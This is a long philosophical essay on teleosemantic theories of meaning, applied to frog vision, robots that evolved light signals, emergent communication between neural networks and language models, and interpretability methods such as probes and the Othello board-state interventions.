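Fodor argued that functions can't settle what the frog's signal means. Suppose the flies near a frog are the only small dark moving things there. Then we can describe the frog's mechanism as a detector of flies or of small dark moving things, and its history of success is the same either way. If the content depends on which description we choose, it isn't original meaning.

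Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and causes are more specific than Fodor allows. Even if being nutritious and being black always occurred together, frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was black.

This answers Fodor's version of the problem, but not every version. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* distinguishes which link in a causal chain a signal represents from which property of that link it represents. Certain neurons in dragonflies respond only to small targets moving in particular directions, and they guide the dragonfly towards its prey. A signal in these neurons could be about the light reaching the eye or about the mosquito that reflected it. Under Millikan's rule, it is about the mosquito, because the receiver has to catch a mosquito. But the mosquito was also small, nutritious and not poisonous, and all these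 properties helped to make the catch a success, so the rule doesn't settle which of them the signal represents. Frequent errors don't explain the problem, since dragonflies catch their prey in about 95% of attempts.

#### Narrowing the function

One solution is to limit a part's function to what the part itself contributes. In Neander's example, an altered form of haemoglobin increased antelopes' uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and survived better. Selection favoured the change for all these effects, but only the increased oxygen uptake is the haemoglobin's own contribution. Papineau uses the same idea to argue that a desire for food is for food itself, not for absorbing nutrients or for reproductive success.

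In the frog's case, however, this solution may remove too much from the content. The tongue mechanism catches things, and the stomach digests them. If the tongue's own contribution is only to catch the target, it succeeds even when it catches a pellet, and the content no longer includes *food*. Shea avoids this by using functions of the whole animal, but then he needs another way to limit the content.

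#### Adding an information condition

Another solution is to require that the signal carry information about its content. Critics of Millikan pointed out that a fly does a frog no good if the fly is diseased or a crow is nearby, so her rule seems to make the content *uninfected food with no crow around*. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of signalling this only if it were sensitive to something that carried that information, and it isn't.

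This reply works only if carrying information means more than raising a probability. Suppose food is within reach at 1% of moments in general but at 90% of the moments when the signal occurs, and 5% of the food is infected in both cases. The signal then raises the probability of uninfected food from 0.95% to 85.5%, so if raising a probability were enough, the signal would carry information about uninfected food too. Requiring the frog to distinguish infected from uninfected food would exclude the unwanted answer, "uninfected food", but the same standard would exclude Millikan's own answer, "food", because the frog can't distinguish food from pellets.

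Shea also requires a correlation, but he relies on causal explanation to exclude the crow, since explanations of why frogs survived don't normally list everything that could have gone wrong and didn't. The correlation requirement is more useful for excluding artificial combinations. If a frog's ancestors happened to eat three species of fly, the content is not *species one, two or three*, because no single reason connects the signal with just that list. Shea admits that the two conditions together still don't decide between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*.

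#### Accepting some indeterminacy

The remaining option is to accept that the frog's signal has no single content. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides a successful catch into steps. A speck crosses the frog's field of vision and forms an image on its retina, a neural state occurs, the tongue catches the speck, the speck turns out to be an insect, and the frog digests it. A later episode may match only some of these steps. Bergman treats each possible content as a separate standard in a "mosaic". When the frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is correct about a speck and incorrect about an insect. The signal is better evidence of a speck, but the frog's behaviour makes more sense if there is an insect. This difference would explain why theorists with different interests choose different contents.

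A different view is that the signal represents all the properties at once. Artiga objects that a dragonfly's signal would then mean something like *small, black, nutritious, unpoisoned mosquito*, which no scientist would say it means. He adds that arriving at a single content isn't enough, since a theory on which every mental state meant *today is Tuesday* would do that too.

Bergman's proposal conflicts with the usual view that truth is all or nothing, because it lets a signal be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. The basic version of his theory also allows the image on the retina as a possible content, which almost nobody accepts, and he leaves open whether to tolerate this or add a restriction. He earlier compared the frog's signal to a vague word like "tall", but he now thinks the comparison probably fails because it is unclear whether any exact height is the cut-off for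 "tall", while the frog's signal clearly meets the conditions for several contents.

Some indeterminacy still seems acceptable for the frog, because the remaining candidates are closely related and all allow for error. It would be much less acceptable if a belief about food could equally well be a belief about specks. Shea expects indeterminacy to decrease as a system gains parts that have to work together. He discusses a brain system that judges either the colour or the motion of a display of dots, depending on which will be rewarded. One signal might mean *most of the dots are red* or *red covers the most area*. Another might mean that the reward depends on the number of dots, or that it depends on the area they cover. Each signal on its own has two possible contents, but only two of the four combinations explain why the system chooses correctly.

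## Robots and software agents that develop their own signals

Researchers who evolve robots can save every generation, and they can start again from new random genomes to see whether the same signal appears. Nobody recorded the frog's evolution, so arguments about what its signal means depend on guesses about what kept its ancestors alive.

### Robots that evolved a light signal

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues bred simulated robots in colonies of ten. Each colony foraged in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which the robots could see from anywhere. To tell food from poison, a robot had to drive onto the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on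 the food disc and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison disc. Each robot could also emit blue light from a ring and see other robots' blue light with a camera.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Ten inputs, for red light, blue light, food and poison, fed directly into three outputs. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third switched its blue light on and off. The robot's artificial genome set the 30 weights, which were random in the first generation. The researchers then copied the genomes of successful robots, with mutation and recombination, for 500 generations. Real robots given an evolved genome behaved as the simulated ones had.

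The researchers varied two things. A colony consisted either of ten identical robots or of ten unrelated ones, and the parents of the next generation came either from the best fifth of the colonies or from the best fifth of all individuals. They ran each combination 20 times and compared it with colonies whose blue lights were disabled:

| | Best colonies reproduce | Best individuals reproduce |
|---|---|---|
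| Identical robots | light raised the score | light raised the score |
| Unrelated robots | light raised the score | light lowered the score |

Two codes evolved when the robots were identical and selection acted on whole colonies. In 12 of the 20 runs the robots tended to light up near the food, and in the other eight near the poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling runs and avoided it in seven of the eight poison-signalling runs. The average score was higher when robots signalled food (260 against 197), probably because a robot can keep its light on while it feeds. But no run switched codes during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done worse. In the two other combinations where light helped, robots signalled poison much less consistently, and four runs switched to signalling food.

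In each robot, the connections that control its light are the sender, and the connections that steer it in response to other robots' lights are the receiver. The selection history involves copying and competition, so it should meet even Kingsbury's requirements. On Millikan's rule, blue light in the 12 food-signalling runs means *food here* and *come here*. In seven of the eight other runs, it means *poison here* and *keep away*. In the eighth, the robots lit up near poison but did not avoid the light, so that signal seems to lack a suitable receiver. Neander's rule might give *grey paper here* as the content of the food signal. That is closer to *food here* than it sounds, because the program counted a robot as feeding whenever its sensor detected the grey paper disc.

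These experiments are nearly twenty years old, and later ones have extended them. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, for instance, uses simulated robots to study how signals about distant food, like the honeybee's dance, could evolve. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) describes the basic difficulty that remains. A signal and a response are each useless or harmful without the other, so selection can easily remove either one before the other appears.

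### What happened when the robots competed

Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that showed others the food risked losing its place. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up far from the food. Other robots still approached the light in 17 of the 20 runs, and these colonies did worse than colonies with no lights.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated why robots would follow such a light. They first made robots emit light at random half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying near it, more of the light came from near the food, and from about the tenth generation robots evolved to approach it. The light helped the robots, but none had evolved to emit it for that reason. By Millikan's standard it was only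 a sign, like the drone's buzz that frightened Fischer's monkeys.

In a second experiment, the emission of light could evolve too. To measure what the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of that distribution and H_max is its highest possible value, then

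I = (H_max − H) / H_max

The measure I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the brightest. The measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would have that value if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

The robots then evolved to emit less light, especially near the food. The information carried by the light, I, fell steeply until generation 46 but never reached zero. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food became less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. At the end, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

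The remaining light still carried some information and robots still tended to approach it, but guiding others to food was not its function. The luring light of the 2007 experiment is a harder case, because biologists would call it deceptive and deception suggests a false signal. When the light shines near food, a robot that approaches gains and the emitter loses, and when it shines elsewhere, the emitter gains and the follower loses. The two never both gain, so by Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao's definition the light has no functional content and cannot be false, though it can still mislead, much as a smoke machine does. In the mating example, by contrast, a low-quality male's display is false because males and females both gain from the displays of high-quality males.

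### Whether the experimenter's score supplies the meaning

The objection to the self-adjusting thermostat, that its engineers had decided what would count as success, also applies to these robots. But the researchers' scoring rule did not refer to blue light. Under the same rule, blue came to mean food in some runs and poison in others, so the rule cannot by itself have fixed what the signal meant. Some signals also had a function the researchers did not want, which was to lure rivals away from food, and this deception made the colonies worse at foraging.

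Food and poison mattered to the robots only because of the score. An animal's food keeps it alive, whereas the robots' food only affected which genomes a program copied. That seems to change what the signals are about, since "food" here means little more than *the place that scores points*, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that they are about anything.

*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016) describes a simulation that also had no score. Simulated robots lived on an island, and their genes spread only if they reproduced. For roughly the first 50 eras of 100,000 time steps each, their controllers ignored incoming signals and they reproduced only by chance. Then they began to reproduce more successfully, and their signals became strongly correlated with their latitude. Such a signal would mean something like *I am this far north*. The researchers still designed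 the island and the conditions for reproducing, but they rewarded no particular outcome. This kind of signalling therefore doesn't seem to require a payoff chosen by an experimenter.

### Neural networks that learn a code for pictures

Neural networks can acquire a code through training instead of evolution. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained two networks on a version of Lewis's game that used photographs. Both networks received the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender's input also indicated which picture was the target, and the sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol, along with the pictures in random order, and picked a picture. Both networks got a reward of 1 if it picked the target and 0 otherwise. They shared no weights and had no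 other guidance, although a vision network already trained to recognise objects had processed the pictures first.

After training, the networks succeeded in 99% to 100% of games. One type of sender used up to 58 symbols, and another used only two. To see whether the symbols resembled words, Lazaridou and colleagues sorted the 463 kinds of object in the pictures into 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons, and measured how far objects that shared a symbol also shared a category. The 58-symbol code scored 46%, which was 27 percentage points above chance. The two-symbol codes roughly separated living things from non-living ones. Lazaridou and colleagues took these results as a sign that the symbols captured general properties of objects.

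Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the experiment in *How agents see things* and tested the trained networks on random noise, which contains no objects. They also used a second version of the game, which Lazaridou and colleagues had designed to encourage concepts. In it, the two networks see different pictures of the same kinds of thing, so the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

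| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The networks' internal states also grouped pictures strangely. On a scale from −1 to 1, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 when they entered the sender and −0.27 inside it. The similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. When Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the sender pairs of noise images and swapped which image was the target, its preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that the sender was comparing the two images.

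For example, the sender might use one symbol when the target is the brighter picture and another when it is the darker one. Two symbols would then be enough to identify the target in any pair that differs in brightness, including pairs of noise images. If photographs of animals also tend to be darker than photographs of tools, the symbols will correlate with living and non-living things, although success in the game doesn't depend on that correlation. The networks presumably compared images in a more complex way, but that could also make their symbols seem to stand for categories when they don't.

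If a symbol's content depends on what explains the receiver's success, this symbol more plausibly means *the target is the picture with more of property F*, where F is some visual property for which people have no word. A defender of the conceptual reading might reply that the symbol means *beaver* and is false when the sender uses it for noise, much as a pellet fools a frog. But the frog gets no food from the pellet, while the receiver still found the target 95% of the time, which would be a coincidence if the symbol were false.

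The networks therefore have a sender, a receiver and a joint history, and their symbols arguably have content, but not the content that observers first read into them. The reward depended on finding the marked picture, not on whether it showed a beaver. The evidence is less clear for the second version of the game, in which the sender's internal representations of pictures from the same broad category became slightly more similar.

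Lazaridou and colleagues also tried mixing the game with training in naming pictures. People who then saw only the sender's word chose the right picture 68% of the time. The sender produced "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, and all ten participants guessed correctly. Later work has looked more closely at the link between seeing and signalling. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), for example, varies how the agents process images and compares the resulting codes.

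### Signals that nobody uses

In the picture game, the receiver has no clue to the target except the symbol, so success shows that it uses the symbol. In more complicated tasks, agents can succeed without communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore separate two tests. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows *positive listening* if some message m changes its behaviour:

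‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the agent's behaviour when it observes o and receives message m, 0 is a blank message, and the bars denote the distance between the two behaviours.

In one experiment, pairs of agents learned to play games in which both could see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then act. The payoffs changed at random each round. One agent learned to send messages that predicted its own next act, but the messages had almost no effect on the other agent. In 89.3% of games with two acts and 99.9% of games with eight, the measured influence was within 2% of the value it would have if messages had no effect.

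Lowe and colleagues then trained agents in games where a program replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages that the agents tried to send still predicted their acts almost as well as in ordinary games, scoring 0.198 compared with 0.202 when there were two acts to choose from. This happened because the same layers of the network produced both acts and messages, so the two became correlated. When separate networks produced them, the score fell to 0.028.

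In the scrambled condition, no receiver could have benefited from a message, so the correlation cannot have had the function of informing receivers. It was a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. An observer who recorded only the messages and the sender's acts would probably have concluded that the agents were telling each other their plans.

It is hard to test whether an agent uses the messages it receives. Removing the messages from a trained network can make it fail only because it was not trained on blank input. Correlations between messages and responses can also mislead, because if the payoffs change every round, an agent that always makes the best response to a truthful message may still perform each act equally often after each message. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, and checking whether the response changes.

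Researchers soon adopted these tests. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) uses them to define genuine communication, and *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) reports an agent that passes the listening test. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and proposes a stricter version. A sender that signals consistently and a receiver that always does the wrong thing in response would together pass both original tests. The tests can establish that a sender and a receiver are present, but teleosemantics also requires a history in which the response was useful.

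### Conventions among language models

More recent experiments use language models that have already learned from human text. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of models play a "naming game". Two randomly paired models each choose a letter, such as F or J. If the letters match, each model gets 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. The prompt contains the model's past rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points. Populations settle on a single letter without central coordination.

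Later studies find the same thing under other conditions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached agreement did so at least twice as fast as simple simulated agents in the classical naming game. In one illustrative run, all 24 agents held the same convention until six of them committed to a rival one. After 162 interactions, the rival had completely replaced the original. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) emphasises that agents earn points only for matching their partner, never for agreement across the population.

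In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the conventions are spontaneous. They argue that the simulation's code makes repeated success more likely by discarding alternatives after a match. They also showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, so the models may be drawing on descriptions of such games in their training data. Ashery and colleagues had pointed out that the payoffs favour no particular letter, even for a player who knows the theory. They are right, so the final choice of letter is a real convention, even if the models' ability to reach one comes from their training data.

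A more basic problem for teleosemantics is that the two models choose at the same moment, and neither knows anything about the world that the other needs to find out. The letter F is therefore just a convention, like driving on the right, and isn't about anything. In the standard naming game, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, the agents have an object to name. The letters in the prompt name nothing, so although these experiments provide a history, they don't give the letters content.

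Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, gave language models a task that does require content. The sender saw four objects from a set of eight, such as a small red circle and a large blue square, and indicated one with a short string of meaningless letters. The receiver saw the same four objects and guessed which one the sender meant, and both then found out the right answer. Chance accuracy was 25%. When the models could see only their last 20 rounds and had 27 possible strings, accuracy rose from 40% in the first 50 rounds to 66% in the last 50. With a private notebook and 25 possible strings, it reached about 87%.

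Some of the codes were ambiguous. In the runs with no notebook, about 75% of objects shared their usual string with another object. Such a string means *object 1 or object 2*, and the receiver relied on only some of the candidates being present to tell which was meant. Models that kept a list of up to ten codes without discarding bad ones accumulated outdated and conflicting entries, and ended at only 53%.

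These strings have senders, receivers and fairly clear contents, but their selection history is weak. The models' weights never changed, and the experimenters prompted the sender to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different ones. A model that reads its record and works out which code to use resembles Lewis's rational players more than Skyrms's urns. The notes in the notebook also describe the code in ordinary words. If a note pairs the string ABA with a small red circle, the string gets its meaning from the note, and it can have original meaning only if the model's use of those words already does. The experimenters contributed much more here than in the robot experiments, because they supplied a strategy as well as a goal.

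### Models that exchange vectors instead of words

Models can also communicate without text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems that pass on several kinds of internal state instead. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers pause one model partway through its computation, combine its activation with one from another model, and let the paused model continue. This improved results by up to 27% over communication in words, with less than a quarter of the computation and no additional training.

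The lack of training is convenient for engineers, but it makes Millikan's requirement hard to meet, because no process had fitted these two models to work together through this channel. One could reply that the receiving model's later layers have a history of using activations from its own earlier layers, and that the imported activation works because it is similar enough to those. The receiver would then have a relevant function, but the sender would not have the function of helping this receiver.

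In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one model passes its whole working memory, the stored results of its computation so far, to a second model, which continues as if it had received the first model's output directly. This is more like memory than conversation. It resembles an animal returning at dusk to food it saw in the morning, except that the earlier and later stages are in different models.

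Other methods train the connection between models. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) adds a small trainable component that converts one model's states into a form another can use. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes training the receiver to use another model's memory, and finds that what the memory has to supply depends on what the receiver can already see. Such training gives at least the receiver's end a history of success with the channel. The developers again supply the reward, but, as with the blue lights, they do not decide what each vector will stand for.

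*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applies something close to Lowe's listening test. Its models produce an answer by repeatedly revising a draft, and the sender compresses its unfinished draft into four vectors. In questions that depended on two facts, each model was given one of them. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from a different question. The substitute was a normal message, so the drop can't be due merely to an unfamiliar blank input. The receiver must have been using something specific to the right message.

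The result doesn't show whether the vectors represented the missing fact or the answer the sender was already likely to give, because either would raise accuracy. Researchers could find out by giving the receiver the same message with a different question that depends on the same fact. If the vectors represent the fact, they should still help, but a hint about the old answer should be useless or misleading.

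## Senders and receivers inside a trained network

In the robot arena and the picture game, the researchers built senders and receivers as separate agents. A single network is one long calculation without that division, and almost every number in it results from earlier steps and feeds into later ones. To apply the teleosemantic requirement to a network, we have to say which parts make a signal and which parts use it.

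### Where to divide the network

The simplest proposal is that earlier layers send and later layers receive. If we cut a network after its fifth layer, the layers before the cut turn the input into a list of activations, and the layers after it turn those activations into an output. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows why both sides of a cut matter with an example from data processing. One program cleans a table of data and passes it to a second program, which analyses it. The table doesn't show which gaps the first program filled with estimates, or what the second program can work out from it. Either program can therefore cause an error even if the table passes between them unchanged.

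But we could divide the network into sender and receiver after any layer. A state in layer 5 is then an output of the sender on one division and part of the receiver's work on another. Godfrey-Smith made the same complaint about neurons. This double role is harmless in itself, since the middle member of Skyrms's chains also receives one signal and sends another. Deciding how far the receiver extends is harder. If mechanisms A, B and C respond to a signal in turn, the receiver could be A alone, A and B, or all three. Artiga accepts that this worry is often sensible, but he thinks it has to be answered case by case.

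Most language models are *transformers*, and splitting a transformer between two layers is too crude a way to separate sender from receiver. Each layer reads a running list of numbers and adds its own results to it, so layer 20 can use something that layer 3 wrote and the layers between did not use. The sender and receiver are therefore groups of components that write and read the same pattern, rather than two halves of the network. Transformers are simpler than brains in one respect, because the calculation within a single pass runs only forwards and has none of the feedback loops that trouble Artiga.

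*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) raises a different doubt. If each layer represents the layer before it, the last layer represents the first, but it doesn't follow that any layer represents what the data are about. Information about that subject may still carry over, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard may carry information about the orchard. On Millikan's rule, though, a state's content depends on what explains the receiver's success, so it doesn't have to pass down a chain of layers. The previous layer's numbers may be only a means to that success, like the light that reaches a frog's eye.

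The philosopher Rosa Cao, asking the same questions about brains, argues that a receiver must be able to gain rewards from its environment by acting on signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron has little of either, so she concludes that signalling between neurons is at most weakly meaningful, and that representing the world requires a receiver on the scale of the whole organism. In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), she also considers whether synapses or non-neuronal cells would make better senders and receivers than neurons. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, thinks it is an oversimplification to say that meaning exists only at high levels of organisation and that lower levels have only quantities of information.

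A single unit in a trained network would probably fail Cao's test, because it always computes the same simple sum. Larger groups of components do better, because their response to one pattern can depend on everything else in the running list, which gives them some flexibility. They don't receive rewards, but training changes each weight according to its own effect on the error, so even a small part of a network has a history of consequences. The most plausible receivers are therefore groups of components larger than a unit but smaller than the whole network.

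### How two layers come to fit each other

Millikan requires the sender and receiver to be adapted to each other. A network with only two weights is enough to show how gradient descent can do this. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, equally often, and the right output is 6x. The first weight, a, turns the input into an activation h = ax. The second weight, b, turns the activation into an output bh. The average error is (ab − 6)², and its derivatives are

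∂L/∂a = 2(ab − 6) · b

∂L/∂b = 2(ab − 6) · a

Each weight's derivative has the other weight as a factor. If the receiver's weight b is 0, the activation has no effect on the receiver's output, so the derivative for the sender's weight a is 0 and the sender doesn't change. If a is 0, there is no signal and the receiver doesn't change.

The direction in which a weight changes also depends on the other weight. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 2 and takes small steps, both weights rise, to about 2.16 and 2.77. An input of 1 then produces an activation of 2.16. If training starts at a = 1 and b = −2, the sender's weight falls below zero and the weights end at about −2.16 and −2.77. An input of 1 then produces an activation of −2.16, but the output is still 6. These two outcomes correspond to the two signalling systems of Lewis's game, with the colours swapped between them, and the starting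 weights determine which one develops.

The trained weights persist, but an activation disappears as soon as the network processes something else. Artiga's definition of a representation applies to types of state, and a particular state counts as a representation because it belongs to such a type. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between currently active beliefs, which a network would hold in its activations, and standing beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. For example, a sleeping person still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France.

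New activations can get derived functions, as a bee's new dance does. If the two-weight network receives an input of 0.5, which never occurred in training, the first pair of weights produces an activation of about 1.08 and the network outputs 3, which is right. Training fixed a rule relating inputs to activations, and that rule covers the new activation. If a fault changed the activation to −1.08, the receiver would produce the output that is right for an input of −0.5, and the signal would be false.

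### What word2vec's vectors are about

Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, is a small network that turns words into vectors. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's kind of theory to an algorithm for producing such vectors, or *embeddings*. In one version of word2vec, the network receives a word and has to predict which words occur near it in a large body of text. It stores two vectors for each word: v, for when the word is the input, and u, for when the word is a possible neighbour. The probability it gives to neighbour c of word w is

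P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to raise the probability of the neighbours that actually occur. (In practice, a cheaper method compares each real neighbour with a few random words.)

Suppose the only possible neighbours are "purr" with u = (1.5, 0) and "tax" with u = (0, 1.5). If the vector v for "cat" is (2, 0), the two products are 3 and 0, and the network gives "purr" a probability of 95%. If "kitten" has the vector (1.8, 0.2), the products are 2.7 and 0.3, and "purr" gets 92%. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors.

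The sender is the mechanism that looks up the vector v when a word comes in. That vector is the signal, and the receiver is the calculation that multiplies it by the u vectors and turns the products into probabilities. The signal is slightly unusual because its numbers are also weights, which remain stored when the word isn't being processed.

On Millikan's rule, the content depends on what explained the receiver's success in training. The receiver succeeded when its probabilities matched the words that occurred near "cat". So the vector means something like *this word occurs near "purr" far more often than near "tax"*, and it directs the receiver to predict accordingly. Mallory similarly argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents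 of its features, and argues that embeddings are *iconic* in Millikan's sense, because changes to an embedding correspond to changes in its content. In the example, moving the vector from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.2) changes the predicted share of "purr" from 95% to 92%, much as a slightly different bee dance indicates a slightly different place.

After training, engineers commonly keep the v vectors and discard the u vectors, which removes most of the original receiver. They may then use the v vectors in another program, such as one that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. That program is a new receiver with its own training, so the same numbers could acquire a further function, as Dennett's coin detector did in Panama. The vector for "dreadful" might come to mean something about reviews as well as about neighbouring words.

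### Reading a state and finding its use

Nobody can read the job of an activation off a formula in a large network, so researchers need tests. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. Suppose a network is doing some task, and Z is a property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural. A pattern of activations represents Z if it meets these conditions:

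1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about Z.
2. *Use*: the network uses that information to do the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can misrepresent Z.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates the tests in causal terms. Features of the input must cause the representation, the representation must cause the network's behaviour, and an experimenter must be able to intervene on it. These tests come close to requiring a sender, a receiver and the possibility of error. They don't require a history of selection, so a network that came together by chance could pass all three.

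Researchers usually test for information with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict a variable Z from the network's activations. If it predicts Z well on new inputs, the activations carry information about Z. But the probe is a receiver that the experimenter has added, and there may be no part of the network that responds to the activations the same way.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several cases that a successful probe may not tell apart. A state may carry information that is useless for the agent's goals, as when a rat's brain registers the texture of a maze wall while the rat looks for food. It may carry useful information in a form that later stages can't easily read, as the retina's output carries the identity of objects. Or it may carry useful information in a readable form that still has no effect on anything.

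*Does the brain represent words?* (2018) took sentence representations from networks trained for very different tasks, such as translation and matching images with captions, and tested whether decoders could recover them from brain scans of people taking in sentences. The decoders did better than chance for all but one network. It seems unlikely that the brain was doing all those tasks the way the networks did, so the decoders' success was weak evidence of what the brain used its activity for.

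A probe alone can't establish error either. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. She reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents the object's location. But her brain states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, and a probe trained on them would learn the reversed code. One has to look at how she uses the information to find the mistake.

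*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the claim that large models are converging on one shared representation of reality. The evidence for this claim is that their activations group inputs in increasingly similar ways. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues later proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, and that much of the similarity disappeared when Gröger's team corrected for this. Landau and Keren recommend finding out which components use a state, because they hold that its content depends partly on those components.

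That requires changing the state and observing the effect, as Lowe and colleagues did with messages between agents. *Causal abstraction* generalizes this method. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following and matches each of the algorithm's variables to a pattern of activations. The match is good if changing a pattern affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the match often appears only after the researcher rotates the activations mathematically. In such cases, the signal is a direction across many units rather than the activity of a single unit.

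The same work gives an example of error in which a network decides whether inputs are the same, and one of its internal states almost always functions as *same*. For one pair of different inputs, the network enters this state anyway and gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the inputs as the same, which helps explain the wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* rejects Harding's third test, arguing that a test for representation needn't mention error because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. This is partly right, since a receiver that always does the opposite of what suits a signal will succeed when the signal is false. But teleosemantics also needs the possibility of error to distinguish a signal's content from whatever happens to cause it. The paper also objects that Harding's tests are relative to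 a task, so a state could represent Z in one task and not in another, which makes the tests somewhat less general. A teleosemanticist can limit this relativity by appealing to the tasks for which training shaped the receiver.

### A network that tracks a game board

The best-known intervention of this kind concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't record the discs' current colours, which may change many times.

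In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists to predict the next move. It received only the names of squares, with no rules and no board. One version was trained on about 140,000 games between people, and another on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. After training on the random games, only 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which shows that the network hadn't merely memorised games.

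They then trained probes to guess from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple *linear* probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up, got more than 20% of squares wrong, little better than with an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong in the best case, compared with roughly 25% with the untrained network, so their accuracy depended on the network's training.

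This shows that the network contains information about the board. The researchers then tested whether the network uses that information. They stopped it partway through a game and chose a square, say one with a black disc. They adjusted the activations from a middle layer onwards until the probe classified the square as white, then let the rest of the calculation run. If the later layers use the state of the board, the network should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

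To score a case, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. They tried ordinary positions and also impossible ones, which no sequence of legal moves can reach:

| | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
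| Impossible positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The predictions followed the altered board almost perfectly. Impossible positions are especially informative because none of them can have appeared in training. If the network's internal board has a function, that function covers new positions too.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect *black* and *white*. The network's code was closer to *mine* and *yours*, relative to the player about to move, and linear probes for these properties were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers. They could then flip a disc by adding a fixed pattern to the activations, which worked about as well as the earlier method.

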